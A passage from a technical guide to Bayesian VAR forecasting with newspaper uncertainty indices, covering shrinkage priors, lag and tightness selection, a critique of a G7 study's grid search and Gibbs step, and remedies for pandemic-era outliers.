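|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 35% | 38% |
| 3 | 50% | 85% | 74% |
| 5 | 50% | 91% | 92% |

A normal prior shrinks weak and strong estimates by the same proportion. The spike-and-slab and horseshoe priors shrink weak estimates more and leave strong ones mostly intact, which would help if one index mattered a lot in two equations and the other three had no effect. The indices still need to be standardised for the horseshoe, which depends on their units, but not for the spike-and-slab, whose spreads are measured in standard errors.

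With 20 coefficients in $\Gamma$, the spike-and-slab prior allows about a million combinations of spike and slab assignments, which a simulation can explore. Boeck and colleagues warn that the number becomes unmanageable in large models. A forecaster could avoid this by applying the prior only to $\Gamma$ and keeping the usual spreads for the lags, but would then need a prior without the Kronecker form.

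### How the priors compare in forecasts

The evidence is much stronger for shrinkage in general than for any particular prior. Robertson and Tallman (1999), whose code the G7 routine builds on, compared Bayesian and least squares VARs on two data sets. The Bayesian forecasts were better, even when the least squares VARs excluded various lags to improve their forecasts.

Sims and Zha compared the two models' forecasts as well as their computing times. They estimated both models on data from 1948 to the end of 1982 and forecast the following quarters. With the structural prior, the outcomes for all series except prices were inside or close to the 68 percent bands. With the independent prior on the forecasting equations, the unemployment rate was largely outside its band because the model predicted too slow a fall. Sims and Zha rightly draw no conclusion about which is better for forecasting.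 The test used a single forecast origin, and the independent version also left out the dummy observations and shrank the other variables' lags more strongly.

Sengupta and colleagues compared three options in the routine: the full matrix-normal-inverse-Wishart prior, a version with a flat prior on $\Sigma$, and a version that is flat on everything. The full prior ranked first in all 14 cases. Its win over the second version means little, because the two differ only in the prior on $\Sigma$, which has no effect on the posterior mean of $B$, and the search ranked the options by point forecast errors. Any difference between them must come from simulation or from how the search broke ties. The third version still includes the dummy rows unless both μs are zero, so comparing it with the full prior is not strictly a comparison between a prior and none.

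Their results for Canada allow a cleaner comparison between SZBVARx and VARx, the same kind of model without shrinkage. Both use the four uncertainty indices. The table gives the root mean squared error for four of the five series.

| Variable | 12 months: VARx | 12 months: SZBVARx | 24 months: VARx | 24 months: SZBVARx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.37 | 0.39 | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| Real exchange rate | 2.22 | 2.10 | 3.93 | 2.97 |
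| Interest rate | 0.46 | 0.34 | 4.35 | 3.33 |
| Oil price | 7.64 | 6.97 | 16.73 | 7.17 |

Shrinkage reduced the error in six of the eight comparisons, by between 5 percent and 57 percent (the oil price at 24 months). It raised the error in the two unemployment comparisons, by 5 and 10 percent. These errors come from one stretch of months at the end of the sample, so there are essentially only two forecasts per series. A single well-predicted turn in the oil price could produce the 57 percent gain.

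Almost none of the improvement can come from shrinking $\Gamma$. The 12-month Canadian model has $\lambda_5 = 0$. The 24-month model, with $\lambda_0 = 0.6$ and $\lambda_5 = 1$, keeps about 90 percent of the estimate for policy uncertainty, 75 percent for geopolitical risk, and practically all of it for the two US indices, by the formula above. The gains come from the lags, the intercept and the dummy rows.

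The closest evidence on the horseshoe comes from single-equation forecasts. *Forecasting in small open emerging economies* (Taveeapiradeecharoen and Aunsri, 2025) forecasts Thai inflation up to a year ahead from more than 450 domestic and foreign indicators. Models that summarise the indicators in a few common factors did best at short horizons, and shrinkage regressions such as the horseshoe did best at longer ones. The horseshoe was designed for settings with hundreds of predictors, and a model with four indices leaves it much less to discard. For a G7 model, a single $\lambda_5$ on standardised indices is a reasonable first choice, which can be checked against a flat prior and a $\lambda_5$ near zero. If those two give nearly the same forecasts, an elaborate prior on $\Gamma$ is unlikely to change them much either.

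## Choosing the lag length and the tightness of the prior

The forecaster must choose eight numbers: the lag length $p$, five λs and two μs. Some forecasters use conventional values and others choose them using the data, and the values can depend heavily on the method. Sengupta and colleagues used an information criterion to choose six monthly lags of the macroeconomic series for their local projections. For most of their 12-month forecasting models, they instead compared past forecast errors and chose one lag.

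### Information criteria

An information criterion adds a penalty for the number of coefficients to a measure of how badly least squares fits, and the forecaster picks the lag length with the lowest total. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

$$\mathrm{BIC}(p) = \ln|\hat\Sigma_p| + \frac{\ln T}{T}\; m(1 + mp + k),$$

where $\hat\Sigma_p$ is the covariance matrix of the residuals with $p$ lags and $m(1+mp+k)$ is the number of coefficients. The Akaike criterion (AIC) has 2 in place of $\ln T$, so it tends to give longer lags. Every candidate should use the same months, or the fits are not comparable.

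In the G7 model each extra lag adds 25 coefficients, which with 315 months raises the BIC penalty by 25 × 5.75/315 = 0.46. To lower the BIC, the lag has to cut the error variance by about 9 percent in each of the five equations, compared with 3 percent for AIC. Monthly macroeconomic series are so persistent that the first lag captures most of the predictable variation, and the BIC is often lowest with one lag. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) compares VARs with one to twelve lags at regular points in the sample, and one lag has the lowest BIC at every point for the United States and Switzerland.

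The euro area results in the same paper show how the criterion can fail. It selects one lag at most points there too, but it selects more lags early in the sample, when the model has more parameters than observations. Least squares can then fit the data almost perfectly, so the first term of the formula falls without limit while the penalty stays finite.

BIC is quick to compute and needs no prior, but ignoring the prior is a weakness when choosing the lag length of a BVAR. BIC evaluates least squares estimates, which the forecaster won't use, and it penalizes all 25 coefficients per lag in full, even if the prior would hold most of them near zero. González-Casasús and Schorfheide (2025), in *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs*, found that lag lengths can rank very differently without shrinkage than they do once the shrinkage is tuned.

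### A long lag length with decay

Many forecasters fix the lag length at 12 or 13 months and let the lag decay $\lambda_3$ shrink the coefficients on distant lags. Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2012), in *Bayesian VARs*, use 13 lags as the baseline for 18 monthly US series in levels, which corresponds to 12 lags of monthly changes. *Local Projections or VARs?* (2025), a guide for macroeconomists, also fixes the lag length of its Bayesian VAR at a conventional value and tunes only the shrinkage.

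The argument for including many lags and shrinking their coefficients is that even a heavily shrunk lag can affect the forecast if there is enough evidence for it in the data, whereas dropping the lag fixes its coefficient at zero. González-Casasús and Schorfheide's calculations support this approach, since adjusting the shrinkage reduced the differences in forecast risk between lag lengths. The form of shrinkage also affects how accurate the intervals are. *Bayesian Shrinkage in High-Dimensional VAR Models* (2025) compares several estimators in VARs with too many variables or lags. Ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients toward zero without a full posterior, often gave competitive point forecasts but understated the uncertainty. The horseshoe prior's intervals remained accurate even in heavily over-parameterised models.

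Using twelve lags in the G7 model removes only twelve of the 327 training months, but it relies on a sensible lag decay. With $\lambda_3 = 0$ and a loose prior, twelve lags bring back the overfitting that the prior was meant to prevent.

### The marginal likelihood

The marginal likelihood is the probability that a model gave to the observed data before seeing them. For a set of tuning values $\theta = (p, \lambda_0, \dots, \mu_6)$ it averages the likelihood over the prior:

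$$p(Y \mid \theta) = \int p(Y \mid B, \Sigma)\; p(B, \Sigma \mid \theta)\; dB\, d\Sigma .$$

The marginal likelihood is also the product of the model's one-month-ahead predictive densities, each evaluated at the observed outcome. Maximising it therefore selects the settings that would have given the best one-month-ahead density forecasts, starting from the prior and updating it with each month's data.

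A single coefficient shows how the marginal likelihood penalises both too much and too little shrinkage. The earlier estimate was 0.30, with a standard error of 0.20. If the coefficient has a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation $v$, the prior predictive distribution of the estimate is normal with mean zero and variance $0.20^2 + v^2$. The marginal likelihood is the height of that density at 0.30.

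| Prior standard deviation $v$ | Posterior mean | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

The marginal likelihood is highest at $v = 0.22$. A tighter prior puts too little probability near the estimate of 0.30, and a looser one spreads too much over values far from it. The marginal likelihoods in the last two rows differ by a factor of nine, although the posterior means are nearly the same. A loose prior can therefore lower the marginal likelihood without harming the forecast, and at $v = 1$ it is lower than when the coefficient is dropped. With a flat prior, the marginal likelihood is defined only up to an arbitrary constant, so a forecaster cannot use it to compare a flat prior on the uncertainty indices with a proper one.

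For the matrix-normal-inverse-Wishart prior the integral has a closed form,

$$p(Y\mid\theta) \;\propto\; \frac{\Gamma_m\!\big(\tfrac{\nu_0+T}{2}\big)}{\Gamma_m\!\big(\tfrac{\nu_0}{2}\big)}\; \frac{|\bar\Omega|^{m/2}}{|\Omega|^{m/2}}\; \frac{|\Psi_0|^{\nu_0/2}}{|\bar\Psi|^{(\nu_0+T)/2}},$$

where $\bar\Omega$ and $\bar\Psi$ are the posterior counterparts of $\Omega$ and $\Psi_0$, and $\Gamma_m$ is the multivariate gamma function. $|\bar\Psi|$ grows with the errors, so the last fraction rewards fit. The middle fraction is smaller the looser the prior is relative to the posterior. If the prior includes dummy rows, the forecaster has to compute the expression with them and divide by its value for the dummy rows alone. Otherwise a high $\mu_5$ gets credit for fitting data that the forecaster invented.

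Carriero and colleagues tested the method on monthly data from 1973 to 2010, choosing the settings again at each forecast origin from the end of 1985. With 13 lags fixed, the best overall tightness was always 0.15, close to the conventional 0.2, and using it cut the RMSE by 1.4 percent on average. Choosing the lag length instead cut the RMSE by about 3 percent. The best length was 3 for the first quarter of the origins, 4 for the next quarter and 13 for the second half, so a longer sample supported more lags. Choosing both the tightness and the lag length cut the RMSE by 3.3 percent.

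Carriero and colleagues also held the lag length fixed and tuned the decay, which started at 1.5 and gradually fell to 1.2. The forecasts were about as good as those from tuning the lag length. For a forecaster with monthly data, this is the best argument for using a long lag length and tuning the decay, since the decay can take any value but the lag length can change only by whole months. Results for Canada, France and the United Kingdom were similar. The gains from tuning are small enough that they consider the conventional values an acceptable substitute when tuning takes too much computation.

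Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2015) combined the marginal likelihood with a hierarchical prior $p(\lambda)$ on the tightness parameters, so that

$$p(\lambda \mid Y) \;\propto\; p(Y \mid \lambda)\; p(\lambda).$$

The forecaster can take the λs at the peak of this distribution or average over it. To average, the forecaster draws a set of λs, accepts or rejects it according to this formula, draws $\Sigma$ and $B$ from their usual posterior given those λs, and forecasts. Because the tightness varies across forecast paths, the intervals reflect uncertainty about how much to shrink. Martin and colleagues describe the same treatment for a discrete set of models, weighting each in proportion to its marginal likelihood times its prior probability. These models could differ in lag length, and averaging over them is attractive when no lag length is clearly best.

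*Bayesian inference, on-line forecasting and model choice for large VAR models* (2026) compares two, four and six lags for six monthly US series, in models whose error variance changes over time. The differences in log marginal likelihood are at most 0.10, and the ranking changes when the sample includes the pandemic months.

The method is generally sensitive to extreme months. Under normal errors, a month that lies $z$ standard deviations from the forecast lowers the log predictive density by $z^2/2$, so one ten-standard-deviation surprise lowers it by 50 and can determine the choice of tightness by itself. *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers* (2026) addresses this problem for the Minnesota prior, choosing the prior's parameters by predictive density and also trying a model with fat-tailed errors.

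The marginal likelihood also measures only how well the model forecasts one month ahead. Suppose one setting gives the oil price an own-lag coefficient of 1 and another gives 0.98. When the price is 10 dollars above its average, their one-month forecasts differ by 20 cents, which is hard to notice among monthly errors of several dollars, but their 24-month forecasts differ by about 3.80 dollars. The one-month evidence would still be the most efficient guide to the two-year forecast if the model were correct. A five-variable linear VAR is certainly not correct, so the settings that forecast best one month ahead may forecast poorly two years ahead.

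### Past forecast errors

Forecasters can avoid that mismatch by tuning on the horizon they care about, as Doan, Litterman and Sims did for the early Minnesota priors. The forecaster estimates the model with each candidate setting on the data up to some past month, forecasts $h$ months ahead and records the error. The forecaster then adds the next month to the estimation data (hence "expanding window"), repeats these steps, and finally picks the setting with the lowest average error. This exercise has to exclude the months that will later be used to test the model.

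The R package behind the G7 study includes *SZ.prior.evaluation*, which does part of this work. It accepts lists of values for $\lambda_0$, $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_3$ and $\lambda_4$, but only one value each for $\lambda_5$, $\mu_5$ and $\mu_6$. It fits every combination and reports the RMSE and marginal likelihood of each, so the two measures can be checked against each other. It forecasts from a single origin, so an expanding window requires a separate loop.

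The main problem with this method is a shortage of evidence. The G7 training data have 327 months. If the first origin comes after ten years, a search at the 24-month horizon has 184 origins, but the forecasts overlap and the period contains only about eight separate two-year windows. With four values for each of eight settings, the grid has 65,536 combinations. Some will do well over eight windows by luck, so the lowest error will overstate how well that setting forecasts. The search also needs index values for the months being forecast. If it uses the actual values, it favors settings that rely on information a forecaster would not have.

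González-Casasús and Schorfheide propose a criterion that does not need a hold-out sample. They estimate the expected $h$-month-ahead forecast loss for each combination of lag length, shrinkage and estimation method, allowing for slight misspecification, and choose the combination with the lowest loss. In their simulations, the criterion did only a little worse than the marginal likelihood when the VAR was correctly specified, and much better when it was not. They also fitted 1,000 seven-variable VARs to US data and found that the best settings for forecasting differ from the best ones for impulse responses. Sengupta and colleagues therefore had good reason not to carry over the six lags from their local projections, but this does not show that one lag is right for the forecasts.

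### Lags of the indices

The number of index lags, $q$, should be chosen separately from the number of lags of the economic series, because those series respond to uncertainty with a delay that has little to do with their own persistence. Each extra month of all four indices adds 20 coefficients to the G7 model, and it must cut the error variance by about 7 percent in every equation to improve the BIC. An extra month of one index adds five coefficients and must cut the variance by only 2 percent, so it makes sense to test the indices one at a time.

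Sengupta and colleagues used BIC to set the four index lags in their local projections, but they left $q$ out of the grid for their forecasting model, so the search could not show whether delayed effects improve the forecasts.

The lag decay $\lambda_3$ in *szbvar* does not apply to lags of the uncertainty index, because the routine treats each one as a separate exogenous variable with the same prior spread. A forecaster can add a decay by standardising the index and dividing the column for $l$ months ago by $l + 1$. A coefficient of a given size then has a smaller effect at longer lags, so the prior on the effect is tighter there. This works only with a positive $\lambda_5$, since rescaling a column changes nothing under a flat prior. A positive $\lambda_5$ is also necessary for comparing values of $q$ by marginal likelihood, because marginal likelihoods are not comparable between models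 with different numbers of coefficients under flat priors.

### The G7 study's grid search

Sengupta and colleagues tuned all eight numbers for each country and horizon with an expanding window on the training data. They minimised a joint error over the five series,

$$\mathrm{MRMSE}_h(\theta)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{5\,|\mathcal{T}_h|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}_h}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big(y_{i,t+h}-\hat y_{i,t+h\mid t}(\theta)\big)^2},$$

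where $\mathcal{T}_h$ is the set of origins and $h$ is 12 or 24. They selected these values:

| Setting | 12 months: all except the US | 12 months: US | 24 months: Canada | 24 months: US | 24 months: France | 24 months: Germany | 24 months: Japan | 24 months: UK | 24 months: Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| $\lambda_0$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
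| $\lambda_1$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| $\lambda_3$ | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\lambda_4$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| $\lambda_5$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $\mu_5$ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| $\mu_6$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The formula adds squared errors measured in dollars for oil, index points for the exchange rate, and percentage points for the other three series. The next table shows the effect, using the 12-month errors of the unshrunk VARx model for Canada. These errors come from the test months, but errors of the same relative size would have the same effect in training. The last column is calculated after dividing each error by the standard deviation of its series.

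| Series | RMSE | Share of total squared error | Share after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.37 | 0.2% | 15% |
| Real exchange rate | 2.22 | 7.7% | 9% |
| Interest rate | 0.46 | 0.3% | 13% |
| Oil price | 7.64 | 91% | 15% |
| Inflation | 0.63 | 0.6% | 48% |

Oil accounts for nine-tenths of the total forecast error. A setting that halved the errors for unemployment, the interest rate and inflation would score worse than one that improved the oil forecast by half a percent. For Japan, where the real exchange rate has varied about as much as the oil price, those two series would have nearly all the weight. In practice, the search tuned the prior to forecast oil and, to a lesser extent, exchange rates. Measuring oil in cents or the exchange rate on a different base would change the weights and possibly the selected values.

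The same λs apply to the unemployment equation, because the prior has one pattern of shrinkage for all equations. A no-change forecast of the oil price is hard to beat a year ahead, so a criterion dominated by oil would probably select a prior close to a random walk. The 12-month models have such a prior, with a product $\lambda_0\lambda_1$ of 0.01. This is fifteen times tighter than the 0.15 that Carriero and colleagues found best for a model with more than three times as many variables. Only the 24-month model for France, at 0.16, is in the usual range.

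Sengupta and colleagues interpret the single lag at 12 months as a sign that first-order dynamics are sufficient at that horizon. The identical settings for six countries may not be strong evidence of this, because all the models forecast the same oil price, which could make the six searches closer to one search repeated six times. Also, with $\lambda_0\lambda_1 = 0.01$, a second lag would have a prior spread of about 0.005 and could hardly change the forecast.

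With one lag, $\lambda_3$ has no effect because it only controls how the prior tightens after the first lag. Its value of 1 in seven of the 14 models reflects how the search broke ties. Other chosen values may be limits of the grid, in which case the best settings may lie outside it. The lowest $\lambda_1$ in the table, 0.05, appears in 12 models, and the lowest $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_4$ appear in 11 each. Five models have four lags and none has more, but the main text does not give a number for the longest lag allowed, $p_{\max}$.

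The criterion also uses only the error in month $h$, whereas the study's accuracy tables average the errors over all months up to $h$, so a prior tuned for the 24th month may not be the best one for the first 23.

The units problem can be fixed simply by changing the weights in the forecast loss. González-Casasús and Schorfheide write this loss as $(y-\hat y)'\,W\,(y-\hat y)$, and the G7 criterion is the case in which the weight matrix $W$ is the identity. One alternative is to divide each variable's squared error by that variable's variance in the training data. For series that wander, it is better to divide by the error of a no-change forecast at the same horizon and origins, because a long past swing, such as the fall in interest rates since the 1990s, raises the variance and makes current errors look small. Either scaling would give unemployment errors a meaningful effect on the lag length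 and prior tightness chosen to forecast unemployment.

### What the zeros for $\lambda_5$ imply

$\lambda_5$ matters most for the uncertainty indices, and it is zero in 11 of the 14 models. If zero means a prior spread of zero, as the formula for the prior implies, then $\Gamma$ is zero in those 11 models and the indices have no effect on their forecasts. Any gain over VARx in those models would come from the prior on the macroeconomic part of the model, mainly from shrinking the lags. The search would even be evidence against the indices, since the best setting on the grid excluded them in those models. This reading fits Sengupta and colleagues' description, in which positive values relax the shrinkage.

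If the models ran on the published version of *szbvar*, zero means a flat prior, and the indices enter the 11 models without shrinkage. That would not be unusual, since Stata's default prior is also loose for exogenous variables, with a tightness of 100 against 0.1 for a variable's own lags. The indices could then have contributed to the forecasts, but the search wouldn't show that they helped, because every alternative on the grid also included them.

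On either reading, the choice of $\lambda_5$ depended mostly on the oil price and is weak evidence on whether uncertainty helps to forecast unemployment or inflation. Anyone with the code can find out which reading applies by running one of the 11 models with and without the four indices. If the forecasts are the same, setting $\lambda_5$ to zero removed the indices.

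## Estimating the model, including through crisis months

Once the forecaster has fixed the lag length and the tightness of the prior, estimating the model takes one matrix inversion. The posterior is

$$B \mid \Sigma, Y \sim \mathcal{MN}(\bar B,\ \bar\Omega,\ \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma \mid Y \sim \mathcal{IW}(\bar\Psi,\ \bar\nu).$$

The quantities with bars are

$$\bar\Omega^{-1} = \Omega^{-1} + Z'Z, \qquad \bar B = \bar\Omega\,(\Omega^{-1}B_0 + Z'Y),$$

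$$\bar\Psi = \Psi_0 + (Y - Z\bar B)'(Y - Z\bar B) + (\bar B - B_0)'\,\Omega^{-1}(\bar B - B_0), \qquad \bar\nu = \nu_0 + T.$$

Sengupta and colleagues write $\lambda_0^2\Omega_0$ where these formulas have $\Omega$.

$\Omega^{-1}$ measures how precise the prior is and $Z'Z$ how precise the data are, and the posterior precision is their sum. Since $Z'Y = Z'Z\hat B$, where $\hat B$ is the least squares estimate, the posterior mean is

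$$\bar B = (\Omega^{-1} + Z'Z)^{-1}(\Omega^{-1}B_0 + Z'Z\,\hat B).$$

This is the matrix version of the earlier formula for one coefficient. It averages the prior mean and the least squares estimate, weighting each by its precision. Each new month adds to $Z'Z$ and leaves $\Omega^{-1}$ unchanged, so the data gradually outweigh the prior.

$\bar\Psi$ adds up three sums of squares: one from the prior's imaginary sample, one from the residuals at the posterior mean, and one from the distance between the posterior mean and the prior mean. The distance term raises the estimated error variance when the data and the prior imply different coefficients.

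### One equation by hand

Take a single equation for unemployment with one lag and one uncertainty index, all measured as deviations from their means so that there is no intercept. Suppose the data give

$$Z'Z = \begin{pmatrix}100 & 20\\ 20 & 50\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z'Y = \begin{pmatrix}92\\ 28\end{pmatrix}.$$

The 100 is the sum of squares of lagged unemployment, the 50 is the same for the index, and the 20 is the sum of their products, so the two regressors are positively correlated. The prior mean is 1 for the lag and 0 for the index. The prior precision on the lag is 25 in units of the error variance, which means a prior standard deviation of one-fifth of a typical error. With the same precision on the index, the posterior mean is

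$$\begin{pmatrix}100+25 & 20\\ 20 & 50+25\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}92 + 25\times 1\\ 28 + 25\times 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.915\\ 0.129\end{pmatrix}.$$

The table repeats the calculation for other precisions on the index. The last column gives the posterior standard deviation of the index coefficient as a multiple of a typical error.

| Prior | Lag coefficient | Index coefficient | Standard deviation of index coefficient |
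|---|---|---|---|
| None (least squares) | 0.878 | 0.209 | 0.147 |
| 25 on the lag, 0 on the index | 0.904 | 0.198 | 0.146 |
| 25 on the lag, 25 on the index | 0.915 | 0.129 | 0.118 |
| 25 on the lag, 2,500 on the index | 0.935 | 0.004 | 0.020 |

The second row corresponds to $\lambda_5 = 0$ in the software, a flat prior on the index. The index coefficient still falls, from 0.209 to 0.198, because the prior on the lag pulls the lag coefficient up, and the lag then accounts for some of what the index explained before. In the last row, the prior holds the index coefficient near zero, and the lag coefficient rises to 0.935 to compensate. A tight prior on the uncertainty indices therefore also changes the estimated persistence of unemployment.

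### Drawing from the posterior

Forecast intervals require draws of $B$ and $\Sigma$, and the closed form makes these easy to produce. For the Canadian model with four lags, each draw takes two steps:

1. Draw $\Sigma$. Generate $\bar\nu$ vectors of five normal numbers with covariance matrix $\bar\Psi^{-1}$, multiply each vector by its own transpose, add up the resulting 5 × 5 matrices and invert the sum.
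2. Draw $B$ given that $\Sigma$. Fill a 25 × 5 matrix $G$ with independent standard normal numbers and compute $B = \bar B + PGQ'$, where $PP' = \bar\Omega$ and $QQ' = \Sigma$.

This direct sampling draws every pair $(B, \Sigma)$ independently from the exact posterior. Sengupta and colleagues describe it under the heading of Markov chain Monte Carlo, but it involves no chain. A Markov chain produces each draw from the one before, so its draws are correlated and the forecaster has to discard the early ones. With 10,000 independent pairs, the simulation error in a posterior mean is one-hundredth of the posterior standard deviation.

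Discarding unstable draws, as the G7 study does, changes the posterior. Suppose the posterior for an own-lag coefficient has mean 0.99 and standard deviation 0.01. Dropping the 16 percent of draws above 1 lowers the mean to 0.987, which shortens the half-life of a shock from 69 months to about 53. The rule also fits poorly with a prior centred on a random walk, since half of the prior distribution for the coefficient lies above 1.

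### The alternative Gibbs step in the G7 study

Sengupta and colleagues also offer a Gibbs sampler, which draws $B$ given the latest $\Sigma$, then $\Sigma$ given that $B$, and repeats. Their step for $\Sigma$ is

$$\Sigma \mid B, Y \sim \mathcal{IW}\big(\Psi_0 + (Y-ZB)'(Y-ZB),\ \nu_0 + T\big),$$

and they state that both approaches are correct. To check this, multiply the likelihood by the two parts of the prior and keep every factor that contains $\Sigma$:

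$$|\Sigma|^{-\frac{T}{2}}e^{-\frac12 \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma^{-1}(Y-ZB)'(Y-ZB)} \times |\Sigma|^{-\frac{d}{2}}e^{-\frac12 \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma^{-1}(B-B_0)'(\lambda_0^2\Omega_0)^{-1}(B-B_0)} \times |\Sigma|^{-\frac{\nu_0+m+1}{2}}e^{-\frac12 \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma^{-1}\Psi_0}.$$

The middle factor is the prior on $B$. It contains $\Sigma$ because the conjugate prior scales the spread of the coefficients by the error variance. Collecting the powers and the exponents gives

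$$\Sigma \mid B, Y \sim \mathcal{IW}\big(\Psi_0 + (Y-ZB)'(Y-ZB) + (B-B_0)'(\lambda_0^2\Omega_0)^{-1}(B-B_0),\ \nu_0 + T + d\big).$$

The printed step omits the distance term and the $d$ extra degrees of freedom (25 in the Canadian model with four lags), so the two schemes are not equivalent, and the printed sampler converges to a distribution that is not the posterior. The printed step would be correct under the independent prior, in which the prior covariance of $B$ does not depend on $\Sigma$, but then the step for $B$ would have to change too.

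Omitting the distance term makes the error variance too small, and omitting the degrees of freedom makes it too large. These errors roughly cancel when the data agree with the prior. In the worked example with a precision of 25 on both coefficients, the average error variance is 0.143 under the true posterior and 0.139 under the printed step, assuming 100 months, squared unemployment values that sum to 100, $\nu_0 = 2$ and a negligible $\Psi_0$.

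The gap grows when a tight prior conflicts with the data, which is quite possible with the 12-month G7 settings. An own-lag coefficient that ends up four prior standard deviations below 1 adds 16 error variances to the correct sum, about 5 percent of the total over 323 months. The mean of $B$ is $\bar B$ in both schemes, so the mistake would have little effect on point forecasts and mainly change the width of the intervals. Direct sampling avoids the problem and is faster.

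### What the 2020 months do to the estimates

These formulas all assume that the errors have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ in every month. *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020* (Lenza and Primiceri, 2020) describes how badly this assumption failed in the pandemic. The US unemployment rate usually changes by about 0.1 percentage points a month, but in April 2020 it rose by 10 percentage points.

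Suppose a model forecasts no change in every month of a 323-month sample. The squared error for April 2020 is 100, while the squared errors for the other 322 months sum to about 3.2. The estimated standard deviation of the errors is then 0.57, compared with 0.1 without April 2020, so the forecast intervals for an ordinary month are almost six times too wide.

The uncertainty indices were also extremely high in 2020, and a month that is extreme in both $y$ and $x$ can determine $\Gamma$ almost alone. Take 300 ordinary months in which a standardised index has no relation to the monthly change in unemployment, and add one month in which the index is 3.5 standard deviations above its mean and unemployment rises by 10 points. The least squares coefficient becomes

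$$\frac{0 + 3.5\times 10}{300 + 3.5^2} = 0.11,$$

with a t-statistic of 3.4, so it looks highly significant. If the index then stayed one standard deviation above its mean for a year, a model with an own-lag coefficient of 1 would add 1.3 points to its unemployment forecast because of that single month.

The prior gives little protection against the outlier. In the 11 G7 models with $\lambda_5 = 0$, the software leaves $\Gamma$ unshrunk. Even with $\lambda_0\lambda_5 = 0.1$, a tight setting for a standardised index, the coefficient in this example falls only to 0.085. The outlier increases the error's standard deviation nearly sixfold, which widens the prior by the same factor, so the prior becomes looser when it should restrain the estimate.

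Crisis months also distort the scale factors $s_j$, because these come from regressions on the same data. An inflated $s_j$ for unemployment makes the prior on lagged unemployment too tight in the oil price and inflation equations. Crisis months can also distort the mean and standard deviation that a forecaster uses to standardise an index. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) avoids this by treating the pandemic outliers as missing when it computes such scaling numbers.

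Lenza and Primiceri show that a few crisis months can distort a VAR's estimates. They used monthly US data on unemployment, employment, consumption and prices from December 1988 to May 2020, with 13 lags and a Minnesota prior whose tightness they estimated. When they treated March, April and May 2020 as ordinary months, those three months out of more than 370 made the estimated prior much looser and the impulse responses explode.

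*Modeling Macroeconomic Variations After COVID-19* (2021) reports a milder version in a VAR of unemployment and industrial production with six lags. On data from 1961 to 2019, both variables respond to an unemployment shock in a hump shape that peaks after eight months and persists long afterward. Adding ten pandemic months removes the hump. The paper's explanation is that the pandemic was a health shock, so a VAR with $n$ variables now has $n+1$ shocks and cannot separate them. It suggests adding measures of the pandemic to the data. In the G7 model these would be extra columns of $x_t$, and without them the newspaper indices are the only exogenous variables that can pick up the effects of the lockdowns.

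### Dropping, dummying or rescaling the months

The simplest remedy is to delete the rows of $Y$ and $Z$ for the worst months. The economists Frank Schorfheide and Dongho Song recommended leaving out March to June 2020. Dropping four of 323 months loses little information. The deleted months can still appear as lags in later rows. With four lags, June 2020 is a regressor through October 2020, so the forecaster should check those rows too.

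Adding a dummy variable for each extreme month, equal to 1 in that month and 0 otherwise, has the same effect as dropping that month's observation if the dummy's coefficient is free, because the dummy then fits the month perfectly. A prior on the coefficient gives the month partial weight instead. If the prior standard deviation is $v$ times the error's standard deviation, the effect on the other estimates is the same as multiplying that month's error variance by $1 + v^2$. *Pandemic Priors* takes this approach and finds that the best prior discards most, but not all, of the signal from the pandemic months.

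Using *szbvar* needs care because the routine would treat the dummies as exogenous variables and apply $\lambda_5$ to them. With $\lambda_5 = 0$, the dummies remove the months completely. In the 12-month US model, $v$ would be 0.1, and the dummies would have practically no effect.

Lenza and Primiceri keep the months and estimate how much larger their errors were. Their model is an ordinary VAR with an extra factor on the errors,

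$$y_t = \mu + \Phi_1y_{t-1} + \dots + \Phi_py_{t-p} + s_t\,\varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma),$$

where $s_t$ is 1 until February 2020, takes a separate value in each of the next three months, and then decays toward 1. Dividing the whole equation by $s_t$ gives a model with constant variance. The forecaster can therefore divide each month's rows of $Y$ and $Z$, including the uncertainty indices, by $s_t$ and apply the closed-form posterior as before.

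The scale factors and the tightness of the prior are estimated together from the marginal likelihood. Rescaling the data multiplies the marginal likelihood by $\prod_t s_t^{-m}$, which penalises large values of $s_t$. Without this factor, discounting a month further would always seem to improve the fit. The estimates are about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May. April 2020 therefore has a weight of $1/70^2$, or 1/4,900, and the coefficient on the index in the example above falls from 0.11 to almost zero.

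The estimated coefficients were very similar to those from a sample that ended in February 2020, so Lenza and Primiceri consider dropping the months acceptable for estimation. The forecasts differ because the rescaled model allows for large errors that may continue for a while. If $s_t$ is 20 in May 2020 and its excess over 1 shrinks by 20 percent a month, as their prior assumes, the errors are still 16 times their usual size in June and 3 times in March 2021. Dropping the months implies that errors return to their usual size at once.

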